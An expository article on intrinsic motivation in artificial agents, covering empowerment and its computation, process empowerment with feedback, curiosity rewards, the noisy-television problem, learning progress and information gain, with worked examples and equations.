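# Intrinsic motivation in artificial agents: objectives without external rewards or designer-chosen variables

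## What does it mean for an agent to act without a reward?

Intrinsic motivation, in artificial intelligence and robotics, is a way of producing behaviour without setting the machine a task. The designer does not write a score for winning a game or reaching a location. Instead, the agent acts to increase a quantity, called an intrinsic objective, that it computes from its own dynamics, policy or model of the world. This could be how fast its predictions are improving or how much influence it has over what it will sense next. The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, where it covers the things people do for their own sake, such as crosswords or gardening.

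Most intrinsic objectives measure how much information passes from one variable to another, and the designer has to choose those variables. In *Controllable Information Production*, Shah and Tiomkin (2026) object that this choice brings outside knowledge into a method meant to work without it, and they propose an objective meant to avoid the problem. Evaluating their proposal requires some terms from reinforcement learning and information theory.

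### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$ and the agent takes an action $a_t$. The environment then moves to a new state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s'|s,a)$. The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. In this model, the state holds everything about the past that could affect the future.

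A robot can seldom observe the full state of the world. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) therefore splits the loop into an actuator $A$, a sensor $S$ and the rest of the world $R$. The agent reads its sensor and acts. Its action changes the world, which determines the next sensor reading. If a robot knocks a cup off a table behind its camera, $R$ changes but $S$ may not.

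In ordinary reinforcement learning the loop carries one more signal. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward $r$, and its goal is to collect as much of it as possible over time. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count: the agent multiplies a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total from that state onward:

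$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\right]$$

The Bellman recursion rewrites this infinite sum as one step of reward plus the value of wherever that step leads:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, with $\gamma=0.9$, its value satisfies $V=1+0.9V$, so $V=10$. Algorithms solve the same kind of equation for every state, and they find the best policy by choosing in each state the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and expected discounted future value. This depends on reward adding up over time. Some intrinsic objectives add up in the same way and can replace $r$ directly, but others score a whole path at once and can't.

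### External and intrinsic reward

These equations don't specify where $r$ comes from. An external reward, or external utility, is a score for states or actions that someone or something outside the agent sets in advance. The signal may still arise inside the body. Moreno-Bote, Haefner, Galiano-Landeira and colleagues (2026), in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior*, count sugar in the mouth as an extrinsic reward, because nature has set its value and the animal cannot change it. They reserve "intrinsic" for rewards that depend on the agent's policy, such as the surprise of an action, $-\log_2\pi(a|s)$. An action the agent takes half the time earns 1 bit, and one it takes one time in sixteen earns 4 bits. If the agent starts taking the rare action more often, the reward for it shrinks.

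That line is narrower than common usage. Moreno-Bote and colleagues themselves list empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's possible action sequences to what it later senses, among the intrinsic motives. But Salge and colleagues compute empowerment over the actions an agent could take, whatever policy it follows, so each state has a single empowerment value for given dynamics. That value may itself be a utility. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead requires that an intrinsic reward use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden properties of the environment. A bonus computed from an object's true position, hidden from the agent but available in the simulator, would fail this test. The broad definition, a quantity computed from the agent's own dynamics, policy or model with no task specified, covers all of these.

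Many systems combine external and intrinsic rewards. Schmidhuber, in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*, writes the total reward as a function of an external part and an intrinsic part, in the simplest case their sum. For what he calls purely creative agents, he sets the external part to zero. The intrinsic reward then has to generate all of the agent's behaviour, whereas in a mixed system it only has to speed up learning of the task.

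### Why leave the reward out?

Rewards are hard to write down. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine an engineer who wants a robot to wash dishes. The engineer could reward the number of clean dishes per minute, then exclude broken ones, then give more reward for delicate glassware and heavy pots, then add terms for energy use and noise. Every term needs a weight, and the weights are arbitrary. If the robot then moves to a student canteen with no delicate glassware, the reward function no longer fits the job, and it may be too late to change it.

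Rewards can also be too rare to learn from. The usual example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent receives a reward only when it finds an object, such as a key or torch, or reaches the exit of a room (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019, *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*). An agent that explores by occasionally trying random actions almost never completes the long sequence that earns the first point, so it has no reward to learn from. Designers often respond by adding intermediate rewards, but these take expert knowledge and often contain unexpected errors. Sometimes they also require the designer to solve the task first. For example, to reward a robot for each step towards its destination, the designer must already know the shortest path, which the robot was supposed to find.

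A more philosophical argument is that if an agent acts to reach goals, something has to explain why it holds those goals and switches between them when it does. A higher goal would need the same explanation. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call this regress the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, the little man in the head who would need another little man in his own. They end it with one permanent objective, under which drives and goals come and go. For example, when an animal gets thirsty, it picks one of two wells and drinks, and the objective remains after the thirst ends. This is a weak argument against external reward, since a single external reward at the top would end the regress equally well. It is a stronger argument against combining many rewards that each need a rule for switching on.

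Moreno-Bote and colleagues note that newborns babble with their limbs to no evident purpose, rats explore mazes when they could stay in a home cage with free food, and monkeys give up rewards for information that brings them no reward. A defender of reward can answer that exploration leads to reward later, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues grant that the standard theory explains curiosity this way. But they object that the theory does not specify the reward function, and that it predicts behaviour will collapse into a few patterns, which healthy animals rarely show. The dispute is hard to settle from behaviour alone. For someone building a machine, rewards are hard to specify and hard to find, which is reason enough to look for an alternative.

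### From play and curiosity to programs

In the 1950s psychologists tried to explain exploration as a drive like hunger. Montgomery proposed a drive to explore, and Harlow a drive to manipulate objects. White objected in 1959 that exploration has different dynamics, because it does not make up for any deficit in the body. Oudeyer and Kaplan's *How can we define intrinsic motivation?* describes several alternative explanations. Festinger held that people act to reduce the conflict between what they think and what they perceive, but people also seek uncertainty. Berlyne observed that the most rewarding situations lie between the familiar and the completely new. White, and later Deci and Ryan, stressed competence and control.

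Most computer scientists quote Ryan and Deci's definition, under which an activity is intrinsically motivated when a person does it for its inherent satisfaction rather than for a separate outcome. Oudeyer and Kaplan use a child's homework to show that an internal motive can still be extrinsic. A child who works to escape punishment has an external and extrinsic motive. A child who works because good marks will lead to a dream job has an internal motive, but it is extrinsic because the job is a separate outcome. A child who works because they enjoy the problems has an intrinsic motive.

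A program needs a more exact definition of intrinsic motivation than enjoyment. *What is intrinsic motivation?* (2007) argues that the psychological accounts were not operational and were sometimes inconsistent. Its own definition, taken from Berlyne, is that a situation is intrinsically motivating if its interest depends mainly on comparing information from different stimuli, whatever those stimuli mean. Seeking surprise qualifies, but seeking food or keeping a battery charged does not, because the measure would depend on which channel reports energy.

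Schmidhuber had been building such agents since 1990. His first design rewarded the agent in proportion to its world model's errors, and a 1991 design rewarded improvement in the model's predictions. He illustrates the second idea with a room where every red box holds a new pattern that is easy to learn and every blue box holds white noise. An agent rewarded for improvement learns to open the next red box. An agent rewarded for error alone would stay at the blue boxes, because no one can learn to predict noise.

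Oudeyer and Kaplan sort possible designs into three families. Knowledge-based models compare what the agent predicted with what it then perceives. Competence-based models measure how close the agent came to a goal it set itself. Morphological models use only the present relations among sensor and motor channels, such as how strongly they vary together, and need no learned knowledge.

### What a formal motive should satisfy

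Most people would say that owning a corkscrew is better than not owning one, even with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, start from this example. People seem able to judge how well prepared they are without a task in mind and without working through every future in which the tool might help. A year later the same authors set out what a good formal version of such a motive should satisfy:

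- It is independent of any task, so that the agent has an incentive to act even when nobody has given it anything to do.
- The agent can compute it from its own perspective, using its own sensor values and world model, with no outside verdict on its performance.
- It applies directly to many combinations of sensors and actuators, with no external tuning. A person who loses a leg or goes blind keeps the same motives and adapts, and a robot's motive should carry over in the same way.
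- It is sensitive to embodiment: one formula should lead different bodies to different behaviour.

Real methods meet these criteria only in part. In their 2013 chapter, Salge and colleagues mostly compute empowerment from the true states of the world, and they note that a poor world model can skew an agent's own estimate. They also acknowledge that anyone applying the measure must still make several choices that can affect the result. "No external tuning" is therefore an aim, and it is useful to compare objectives by how many such choices remain.

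### Entropy, mutual information and channel capacity

Entropy measures uncertainty about a variable before anyone observes it. For a variable $X$ with outcome probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)$$

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit with logarithms to base 2; natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats. The conditional entropy $H(Y|X)$ is the average uncertainty about $Y$ that remains after learning $X$. Mutual information is the difference between the two, and it comes out the same in either direction:

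$$I(X;Y)=H(Y)-H(Y|X)=H(X)-H(X|Y)$$

Suppose an agent faces a panel with two buttons and two lamps. Each button lights its own lamp 90% of the time and the other lamp the remaining 10%. If the agent presses both buttons equally often, each lamp lights half the time and the entropy of the lamps is 1 bit. Knowing which button the agent pressed reduces this entropy to $-0.9\log_2 0.9-0.1\log_2 0.1\approx 0.47$ bits, so the mutual information between button and lamp is about 0.53 bits.

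This figure depends on how the agent presses. If it chooses the left button 80% of the time, the mutual information drops to about 0.36 bits, and if it only ever presses the left one, to zero, because there is no longer any choice for the lamps to reveal. Channel capacity removes the dependence by taking the largest value over all ways of distributing the inputs, with the wiring held fixed:

$$C=\max_{p(x)} I(X;Y)$$

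On a symmetric panel, pressing the buttons equally often is best, so the capacity is about 0.53 bits. It would be 1 bit with perfect wiring and zero if the lamps lit at random. Capacity describes what the agent could do with the panel, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent presses anything.

### What the designer supplies

A designer chooses the body, sensors and possible actions of every artificial agent, including reward-driven ones, so these choices do not distinguish one objective from another. The designer's other inputs, which are a utility, the variables that the objective measures, and the principle itself, distinguish objectives better.

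If an agent gets one point of utility each time the left lamp lights, it presses the left button and has no reason to press the right one.

Suppose the designer drops the score and sends the agent to whichever room gives its button presses the most influence, measured in bits. The first room holds the panel just described, which makes no sound. In the second, the lamps flicker at random, but each button always sounds its own tone. If the designer measures information from buttons to lamps, the agent goes to the first room, which has 0.53 bits to the second's zero. If the designer measures information from buttons to sounds, it goes to the second, which has 1 bit to the first's zero. The choice of target variable therefore decides where the agent goes, even though neither room is rewarded. Shah and Tiomkin object to this input from the designer. Oudeyer and Kaplan explicitly allow it, since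 a measure in their framework may use fewer channels than the robot has.

The principle is the decision to treat more information as better, along with settings such as how many steps ahead to look. If the sign were reversed, the same agent would head for the room where its buttons do least. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) makes this point about curiosity and open-ended learning, where methods can do without a fixed task but an engineered signal such as novelty or prediction error still defines what counts as progress. The same is true of any objective a researcher writes down, including Shah and Tiomkin's, which is based on how fast a system's motion makes nearly identical states distinguishable. They claim to do without a utility or chosen variables, and to have derived their principle from optimal control, the theory of steering a system at the lowest cost, rather than postulating it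 as earlier work did.

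## How does empowerment turn influence over the future into a motive?

Empowerment measures how many different futures an agent could reliably bring about and then tell apart with its own sensors. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) drew partly on the board game Othello, where players do well to prefer positions that leave them more legal moves, and looked for a similar rule for any body with sensors and actuators. They treated the agent's actions as signals sent into the world and its later sensor reading as the signal received, then measured the capacity of that channel. They did not simply count the available actions, because a hundred actions that all have the same result give an agent no control.

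For an agent that starts in state $s$ and looks $n$ steps ahead, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_0,\dots,a_{n-1})} I(A_0,\dots,A_{n-1};\,S_n\mid s)$$

Here $A_0,\dots,A_{n-1}$ is a sequence of $n$ actions, $n$ is the horizon, and $S_n$ is the sensor reading after the last action. The maximum is over all ways of assigning probabilities to the sequences. Empowerment is zero when every sequence leads to the same reading and reaches its highest possible value when each leads to a different one.

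The maximum matters because actions are often redundant. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) describes an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picked all 100 equally often, the mutual information would be less than 0.1 bits. The best distribution gives half the probability to the last action and half to the other 99 together, which yields 1 bit, the correct value for a choice between two outcomes.

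### Imagined actions and real ones

To choose its next action, an agent driven by empowerment predicts the state that each available action would lead to, calculates the empowerment of each of those states, and takes the action that leads to the state with the highest empowerment. Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025) stress in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation* that the agent never carries out the action sequences considered within each calculation. The distribution over sequences that achieves the maximum in that calculation is therefore not the agent's policy.

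Jung and colleagues compare this to a goalkeeper before a penalty. A goalkeeper who knows nothing about the kicker stands in the middle of the goal, because every part of it is within reach from there. The middle is a good position because of the dives the goalkeeper could make from it, even before making any.

An agent may therefore reach a highly empowered state and stay there. Salge and colleagues accept this. They hold that empowerment identifies good states to be in once the agent knows the local dynamics, but gives it no reason to explore for the sake of learning, so they regard empowerment as a complement to curiosity.

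### Counting cells on a grid

In a simple example, an agent is on a large square floor surrounded by walls. At each step, it can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put. A move into a wall leaves it where it is, and its sensor reports its exact position. Nothing is random, so the sequence of moves determines the final position, and the mutual information between the two equals the entropy of the final position. That entropy is largest when all reachable cells are equally likely, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of cells within reach.

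| Start | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |

On open floor, the agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ cells in $n$ steps. There are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 destinations, because sequences such as "left, then up" and "up, then left" end in the same cell.

An agent that starts in the corner and follows two-step empowerment moves away from the walls without any external reward for doing so. It can reach 6 cells from the corner and 8 from the next cell along either wall, so it moves there. A step away from that wall raises the number to 11, and two further steps raise it to 12 and then 13. Once the agent is two cells from both walls, no neighbouring cell lets it reach more than 13, so it has no reason to go on.

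Noise can reduce empowerment. Suppose wind blows over the open floor, and one time in five it overrides the agent's move and drops it at random on one of the five cells within one step. The agent now lands on the cell it chose with probability 0.84 and on each of the other four with probability 0.04. If it picks its moves evenly, its final position is as varied as before, with an entropy of 2.32 bits. But 0.95 bits of uncertainty remain even when the move is known, so one-step empowerment falls to 1.37 bits. A sheltered corner now has higher empowerment, at 1.58 bits.

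If the wind always determined where the agent landed, the agent could still end up on any of the five cells, but its empowerment would be zero, because the subtraction removes variety that the agent cannot choose. Influence that never reaches the agent's sensors doesn't count either. As *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) notes, only information that is both actionable and perceivable contributes.

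### The box and the maze

In 2005, Klyubin and colleagues computed five-step empowerment around a box on an infinite grid. Without a box, the agent can reach 61 cells from anywhere, which is 5.93 bits. An immovable box blocks some paths, which lowers empowerment near it to as little as 5.86 bits. If the agent can see the box, changing only the box's dynamics so that the agent can push it raises empowerment near it to as much as 7.79 bits under the same formula. Different routes to the same cell can then leave the box in different places, so the agent can produce more distinguishable outcomes.

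The result also depends on the sensor, as it did in the two rooms with lamps and sounds. When Klyubin and colleagues left the position of the pushable box out of the sensor reading, empowerment went back to 5.93 bits everywhere, although the agent could still push the box.

An agent that seeks empowerment is drawn to a box it can push and see, whether or not the box is useful. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that an assistant trying to empower a person can prefer an interface with unlimited influence over things irrelevant to all of the person's possible goals, and reject one that would let the person attain every goal. In the paper's simulations of random environments, empowerment and a measure of goal attainment were correlated, but they agreed on the best state only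 about half the time.

In a second experiment, Klyubin and colleagues mapped empowerment across a maze of 100 cells. With a horizon of one step, empowerment depends only on the walls next to the agent. At ten steps, it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or roughly 23 to 85 reachable cells, and the high values lie in cells with a short average distance to the rest of the maze. The ten-step calculation was thus a fair guide to a property of the whole maze. Salge and colleagues caution that no one knows how generally this holds. In a later study with a box, the relation did not hold where the box was beyond the horizon.

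Looking further ahead does not always help. With 100 steps, the agent could reach every cell of the maze from every other cell, so every cell would have the same empowerment and the agent would have no reason to move. A sensor that recorded every past action would also make empowerment the same everywhere, because each sequence of actions would produce a different reading. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods who could do and know everything and had to act through limited avatars. Empowerment can differ between places only if the agent's reach and senses have some limits.

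### Finding the best distribution

In a world without noise, a program can compute empowerment by counting outcomes. With noise, it has to find the best distribution over sequences. The standard method is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which dates from 1972:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability. None may start at zero, because the algorithm only ever multiplies probabilities and could not revive it.
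2. Work out how likely each final reading $s'$ is overall, by averaging over the sequences with their current probabilities.
3. For each sequence $a$, calculate how far its own outcomes differ from that average: $d(a)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|a)\ln\frac{p(s'|a)}{p(s')}$. The average of $d(a)$ over all sequences is the current estimate of empowerment, in nats.
4. Multiply the probability of each sequence by $e^{d(a)}$, then rescale all of them so that they add up to one.
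5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimate stops changing.

On the open floor with a horizon of two, each of the 25 action sequences starts with probability 1/25. Five of them end where the agent began, so that cell has probability 5/25. Only one ends two steps to the left, so that cell has probability 1/25. The initial estimate is 3.54 bits. In step 4 the algorithm multiplies the probability of each sequence that returns to the start by 5, and the probability of the one that ends two steps to the left by 25. After rescaling, all 13 cells have probability 1/13, and the estimate is 3.70 bits, which is the exact answer. With noise, the algorithm needs more rounds.

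Leaving the probabilities equal would save this work, but it gives poor results at longer horizons. Jung and colleagues show this with a three-state world that contains a trap. In one of the states, the agent can choose between two outcomes. As the horizon grows, more and more of the possible sequences end in the trap. The effective number of choices then falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five if the probabilities are equal, but stays at 2 with the best distribution.

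Empowerment takes a lot of computation mainly because there are so many action sequences to try. With five possible moves at each step, there are 25 sequences of two steps, 3,125 of five and 9,765,625 of ten, although the agent can reach only 221 cells in ten steps on open floor. Salge and colleagues reduced the computation in deterministic worlds by trying a random sample of sequences and counting the distinct outcomes. If a random sequence reaches a state with probability $p$, then $m$ samples find that state with probability $1-(1-p)^m$. When $p$ is 1%, a hundred samples find the state about 63% of the time, so the method tends to miss outcomes that few sequences reach. An alternative is to keep only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and build longer ones from where they end.

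### From grids to pendulums

Empowerment is difficult to define for robots because their positions and speeds vary continuously. If an agent could choose a real number and sense the result, both with perfect precision, a single action would carry unlimited information and empowerment would be infinite. Whoever calculates empowerment therefore has to assume some noise, even in a simulation that has none. Dividing the space into cells also keeps empowerment finite, but it introduces errors. If a program rounds positions to whole numbers, an agent that moves in steps of 0.2 appears more empowered at 1.5 than at 1.0, only because 1.5 is a rounding boundary.

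Jung and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the predicted outcome of each sequence and estimated $d(a)$ from 200 random samples per sequence. The computation per round of the algorithm grows with the square of the number of sequences, so they used horizons of three or five decisions and held each action for several simulation steps where they needed to look further ahead. They tried the method on three standard control problems, giving the agent the true dynamics but no goal.

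On a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it in one go, the agent swung it back and forth to build up energy, then balanced it upright. A conventional controller that Jung and colleagues had set to reach the upright position as fast as possible behaved almost identically. On a simulated bicycle, the agent kept its balance for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and many of the falls began from positions from which no rider could have recovered. On the acrobot, a two-link robot resembling a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips, the agent swung up into a handstand and held it.

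These tasks suit empowerment well because an upright pendulum can quickly reach many states, while a fallen bicycle can do nothing and so has zero empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that the agent will not seek a state someone wants if that state is not highly empowered.

The experiments also relied on the researchers' design choices, even though the agent was given no goal. The acrobot could not hold a handstand with its two basic actions, full force in either direction, so Jung and colleagues added a third, a balancing controller they had designed for that position. They set the noise, horizon and action length separately for each task, and report that they knew no better way than trial and error. With too little noise, every action sequence looks distinct and all states score near the maximum, while with too much, the agent cannot tell its actions apart.

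In another experiment, the agent had to learn the pendulum's dynamics as it acted. Empowerment alone would not make it explore, so Jung and colleagues raised the score of any state that the learned model predicted poorly, up to the maximum possible empowerment.

Later methods mostly tried to avoid listing the sequences. If the effect of actions is roughly linear near the current state and the noise is Gaussian, the channel splits into independent directions, and the capacity is

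$$C=\max_{P_1+P_2+\dots\le P}\;\sum_i \tfrac12\log(1+g_iP_i)$$

where $P$ is a limit on the total strength of the actions, $P_i$ is the share spent on direction $i$, and $g_i$ says how strongly actions in that direction show up above the noise. A procedure called water-filling finds the best shares, with more going to the directions where actions have the most effect. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still computes empowerment this way, and *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023) uses a related calculation to connect empowerment with how sensitive a system is to small disturbances. For camera images, *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) first compresses the picture and then estimates the information between actions and states in the compressed space.

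Mohamed and Rezende took another route in 2015, with a variational estimate, which replaces a quantity that is hard to compute with a bound that a neural network can learn to tighten. A network $q$ looks at the starting state and the final state $S'$ and guesses which sequence $A$ the agent used. For any such network,

$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\; H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A\mid S',s)\big]$$

The right-hand side gets closer to the true information as the network's guesses improve. Training can use sampled sequences instead of enumerating all of them. The result is only a lower bound, so a low score may mean either that the agent has little influence or that the network's guesses are poor.

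### Probing with eyes open

All of these calculations are open loop, meaning that the imagined agent carries out each probe as a fixed sequence of actions, without reacting to what happens along the way. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) acknowledged that their agent selected its probes "blindly", and said that using feedback was possible but harder to compute. In 2013 Salge and colleagues guessed in a footnote that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios.

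Whether an agent plans all its actions in advance or adjusts them as it goes makes a large difference where one mistake is fatal. A person can walk along a narrow bridge in the wind by correcting each step, but would probably fall off if every step were fixed in advance. An agent that considers only fixed action sequences therefore concludes that it has little control on the bridge, although it could cross. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra had found the same problem in *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), in a grid world where chance events could send the agent back to its start. Empowerment was highest inside a corridor when they measured it with fixed action sequences, but highest in the open centre when the actions could respond to the current state.

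Tiomkin and colleagues proposed process empowerment in 2025 as an exact measure with feedback. Written for actions at times 0 to $T$ and a final reading at $T+1$, it is

$$\mathfrak{E}_{PR}(s_0)=\max_{\{\pi(a_t\mid a_0^{t-1},\,s_0^t)\}} I(S_{T+1};\,S_1^T,A_0^T\mid s_0)$$

where $A_0^T$ stands for all the actions and $S_1^T$ for all the readings before the last. This changes the definition in two places. The maximum now runs over policies that choose each probing action in the light of everything sensed so far. And the source of the information is now the whole path, readings included, where before it was the actions alone. If nothing is random, the actions determine the readings, and the new value equals the old one.

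The solution has a structure that the original lacks. At each moment $t$ of the imagined path, the best policy picks an action with probability

$$\pi(a_t\mid a_0^{t-1},s_0^t)\;\propto\;\exp\big(\mathfrak{E}_{\text{future}}+\mathfrak{E}_{\text{past}}\big)$$

The future term is the information that the rest of the path will carry about the final state, given what has already happened. The past term reflects how closely the path so far is tied to that final state. A good probing action therefore keeps later choices open and leads somewhere predictable. Each term depends on the policies at other times, so Tiomkin and colleagues solve for all the policies together. Their algorithm starts from random policies, computes the probability of each path given its final state, updates every policy by the formula above, and repeats the last two steps.

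They tested it in three small worlds. In the Windy Bridge, the agent starts in a narrow strip on the left, and a bridge three cells long, with water on both sides, leads to open ground on the right. Falling into the water is irreversible. With probability $\alpha$, the wind moves the agent to a random neighbouring cell instead of the one it chose. Open-loop empowerment drops towards the middle of the bridge and rises again only beyond it, so an agent that always moves to a higher value stays on the left, whereas process empowerment rises all the way across. The two measures are equal when there is no wind, and the gap widens as $\alpha$ grows. At $\alpha=0.3$, process empowerment averages 2.49 nats (about 3.6 bits) over the whole world.

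The other two tests combine empowerment with a simple planner supplied in advance. The agent can only change its speed, as a vehicle does. With probability $\alpha$, noise moves it at random. Otherwise, it follows empowerment with probability $\zeta$ and the planner with probability $1-\zeta$.

In the Hallway, the planner always pushes to the right, where a horseshoe-shaped obstacle blocks the way. Without noise, an agent that follows only the planner gets caught a third of the time. If open-loop empowerment with a horizon of 3 is added, the agent avoids the obstacle, but this stops working once $\alpha$ reaches 0.2, while process empowerment still gets the agent through. In the Race, the planner drives the agent around a circular track but pushes it off at a few places, which is fatal. With $\alpha=0.25$, open-loop empowerment fails almost completely, while process empowerment mostly keeps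 the agent on the track. Tiomkin and colleagues use the term "empowerment cushioning" for the way empowerment keeps the agent where it can still recover as it follows the planner's direction.

These are demonstrations on small grids, chosen to bring out the difference between the two measures. Tiomkin and colleagues report example paths and average empowerment values but no success rates, so the results show that feedback can matter, but not how often it does. The computation still grows exponentially with the horizon, and it has to find whole policies, whereas the older version only had to find fixed action sequences. A version for continuous worlds is left to future work.

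A deeper problem with the definition is that chance events the agent merely observes can count towards its empowerment, because the source now includes the intermediate readings. Suppose an agent's actions do nothing, and a coin lands at the first step and stays there until the second. The first reading predicts the second perfectly, so process empowerment is 1 bit, although the agent's original empowerment is zero.

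The same thing happens on the bridge. There the agent sees the full state, and what comes next depends only on the current state and action, so the information in the definition reduces to

$$I(S_{T+1};\,S_1^T,A_0^T\mid s_0)=H(S_{T+1}\mid s_0)-H(S_{T+1}\mid S_T,A_T)$$

The formula subtracts only the randomness of the last step, so earlier gusts that scatter the agent over more cells can raise the score. Even probes that ignored the sensors would score at least as high as under the open-loop measure, so the gap between the two measures on the Windy Bridge includes both the benefit of feedback and a contribution from the wind. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that the measure includes the influence of noise. They chose this form because it allows a Blahut–Arimoto-type algorithm, and they had no comparable algorithm for a version that counts only the effect of the actions.

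Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop definition that does exclude the coin. It rests on directed information, which adds up, step by step, what the actions so far reveal about the next state beyond what the earlier states already reveal:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} I(A_1,\dots,A_t;\,S_t\mid S_0,\dots,S_{t-1})$$

The agent may still react to everything it senses, but it gets credit only for what its actions add, which is zero in every term for the agent with the coin.

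## What do curiosity, skill discovery and predictive information reward?

Empowerment doesn't reward an agent for learning how its world works, so Jung and colleagues had to add a bonus for states that their model of the pendulum predicted poorly. Curiosity objectives use this kind of bonus as the reward itself. Skill discovery extends empowerment from single actions to whole patterns of behaviour, while predictive information is calculated only from sensor readings, not actions.

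### Prediction error and the noisy television

The simplest curious agent learns a model $f$ that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Its reward is the model's error:

$$r_t=\lVert s_{t+1}-f(s_t,a_t)\rVert^2$$

The curiosity reward compares a prediction with an outcome, so it does not measure information passing from a source to a target. The designer still chooses which features of the state the model must predict. The agent goes where its model predicts poorly, then moves on as the model improves and the reward shrinks.

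*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) trained agents on this kind of reward alone. They learned to play many Atari games, a Mario agent got through more than 11 levels, a simulated four-legged robot developed something like a walk, and two Pong players kept up rallies. Game design partly explains these results, since designers lay out levels to lead a player onwards. In some Atari games, exploring did not raise the score.

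Prediction error fails as a reward when part of the world stays unpredictable however long the agent watches, like the white noise in Schmidhuber's blue boxes. The standard example is a television showing static, which keeps the agent in front of the screen. In the 2018 study, adding such a television to a maze drastically slowed learning, although some agents eventually found the maze's reward consistently.

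But prediction error mixes two kinds of uncertainty. More data can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world. A model that correctly assigns probability 1/2 to each side of a fair coin has nothing left to learn from more tosses, yet the surprise of each toss, $-\log_2 p$, is still 1 bit.

One remedy is to predict only the features of the state that the agent can affect. To find them, a second network learns to predict the agent's action from two successive states, ignoring anything that doesn't help, such as static on a distant screen. But *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this fails when the agent has a remote control, because its own button presses then cause the noise.

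*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018) measures novelty without predicting the future. A fixed network with random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list. The second network's error is the reward, and it tends to be high on observations unlike those the network has trained on. A screen that keeps showing new images can therefore keep the reward high. In a test reported in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with this reward spent two to four times as long in a room with a television as an agent that pursued a goal. The television lowered its success rate by about 11%, compared with 8% for the other agent.

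### Rewarding what the agent learns

Schmidhuber's 1991 design rewards the fall in prediction error instead:

$$r_t=\text{error of the old model}-\text{error of the new model}$$

On average, the agent gets no reward for static, because both errors stay large, or for a transition it has already mastered, because both are small.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) introduces a modern version called Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation. Another predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is this expected old error minus the actual new error, both on a logarithmic scale. Because a random observation may happen to fall close to the old prediction or far from it, comparing the new error with an average old error makes the reward steadier.

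Learning progress looks at how well the model predicts. Information gain looks at what an observation reveals about the model itself. If $\Theta$ stands for the unknown parameters of the world and $D$ for the data so far, the expected gain from taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$I(S';\Theta\mid s,a,D)=H(S'\mid s,a,D)-H(S'\mid s,a,\Theta)$$

The source is the parameters and the target is the next state $S'$. The first term is the agent's total uncertainty about $S'$. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the true parameters, so subtracting it removes the uncertainty due to the world's randomness.

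Suppose a coin has an unknown bias and the agent considers every bias equally likely. The first toss gives, on average, about 0.28 bits of information about the bias. After a hundred tosses with roughly equal numbers of heads and tails, the next toss gives only about 0.007 bits, although its outcome still carries almost 1 bit of surprise. Similarly, an agent that maximises true information gain may watch television static for a while to learn how random it is, but then has little reason to keep watching.

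Little and Sommer (2011), in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*, tested a close relative of this quantity. They defined an agent's missing information as the total divergence, in bits, between the true transition probabilities and the agent's estimates. The agent can't calculate this, because it doesn't know the truth. But Little and Sommer proved that it can calculate how far the next observation should reduce the total, from its own data and prior beliefs:

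$$\mathrm{PIG}(a,s)=\sum_{s^*}\hat\theta_{s^*}\,D_{KL}\big(\hat\theta^{\,\text{after } s^*}\,\big\|\,\hat\theta\big)$$

Here $\hat\theta$ holds the agent's current estimates of where action $a$ leads, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far each possible outcome $s^*$ would shift them. The agent weights each shift by the outcome's estimated probability.

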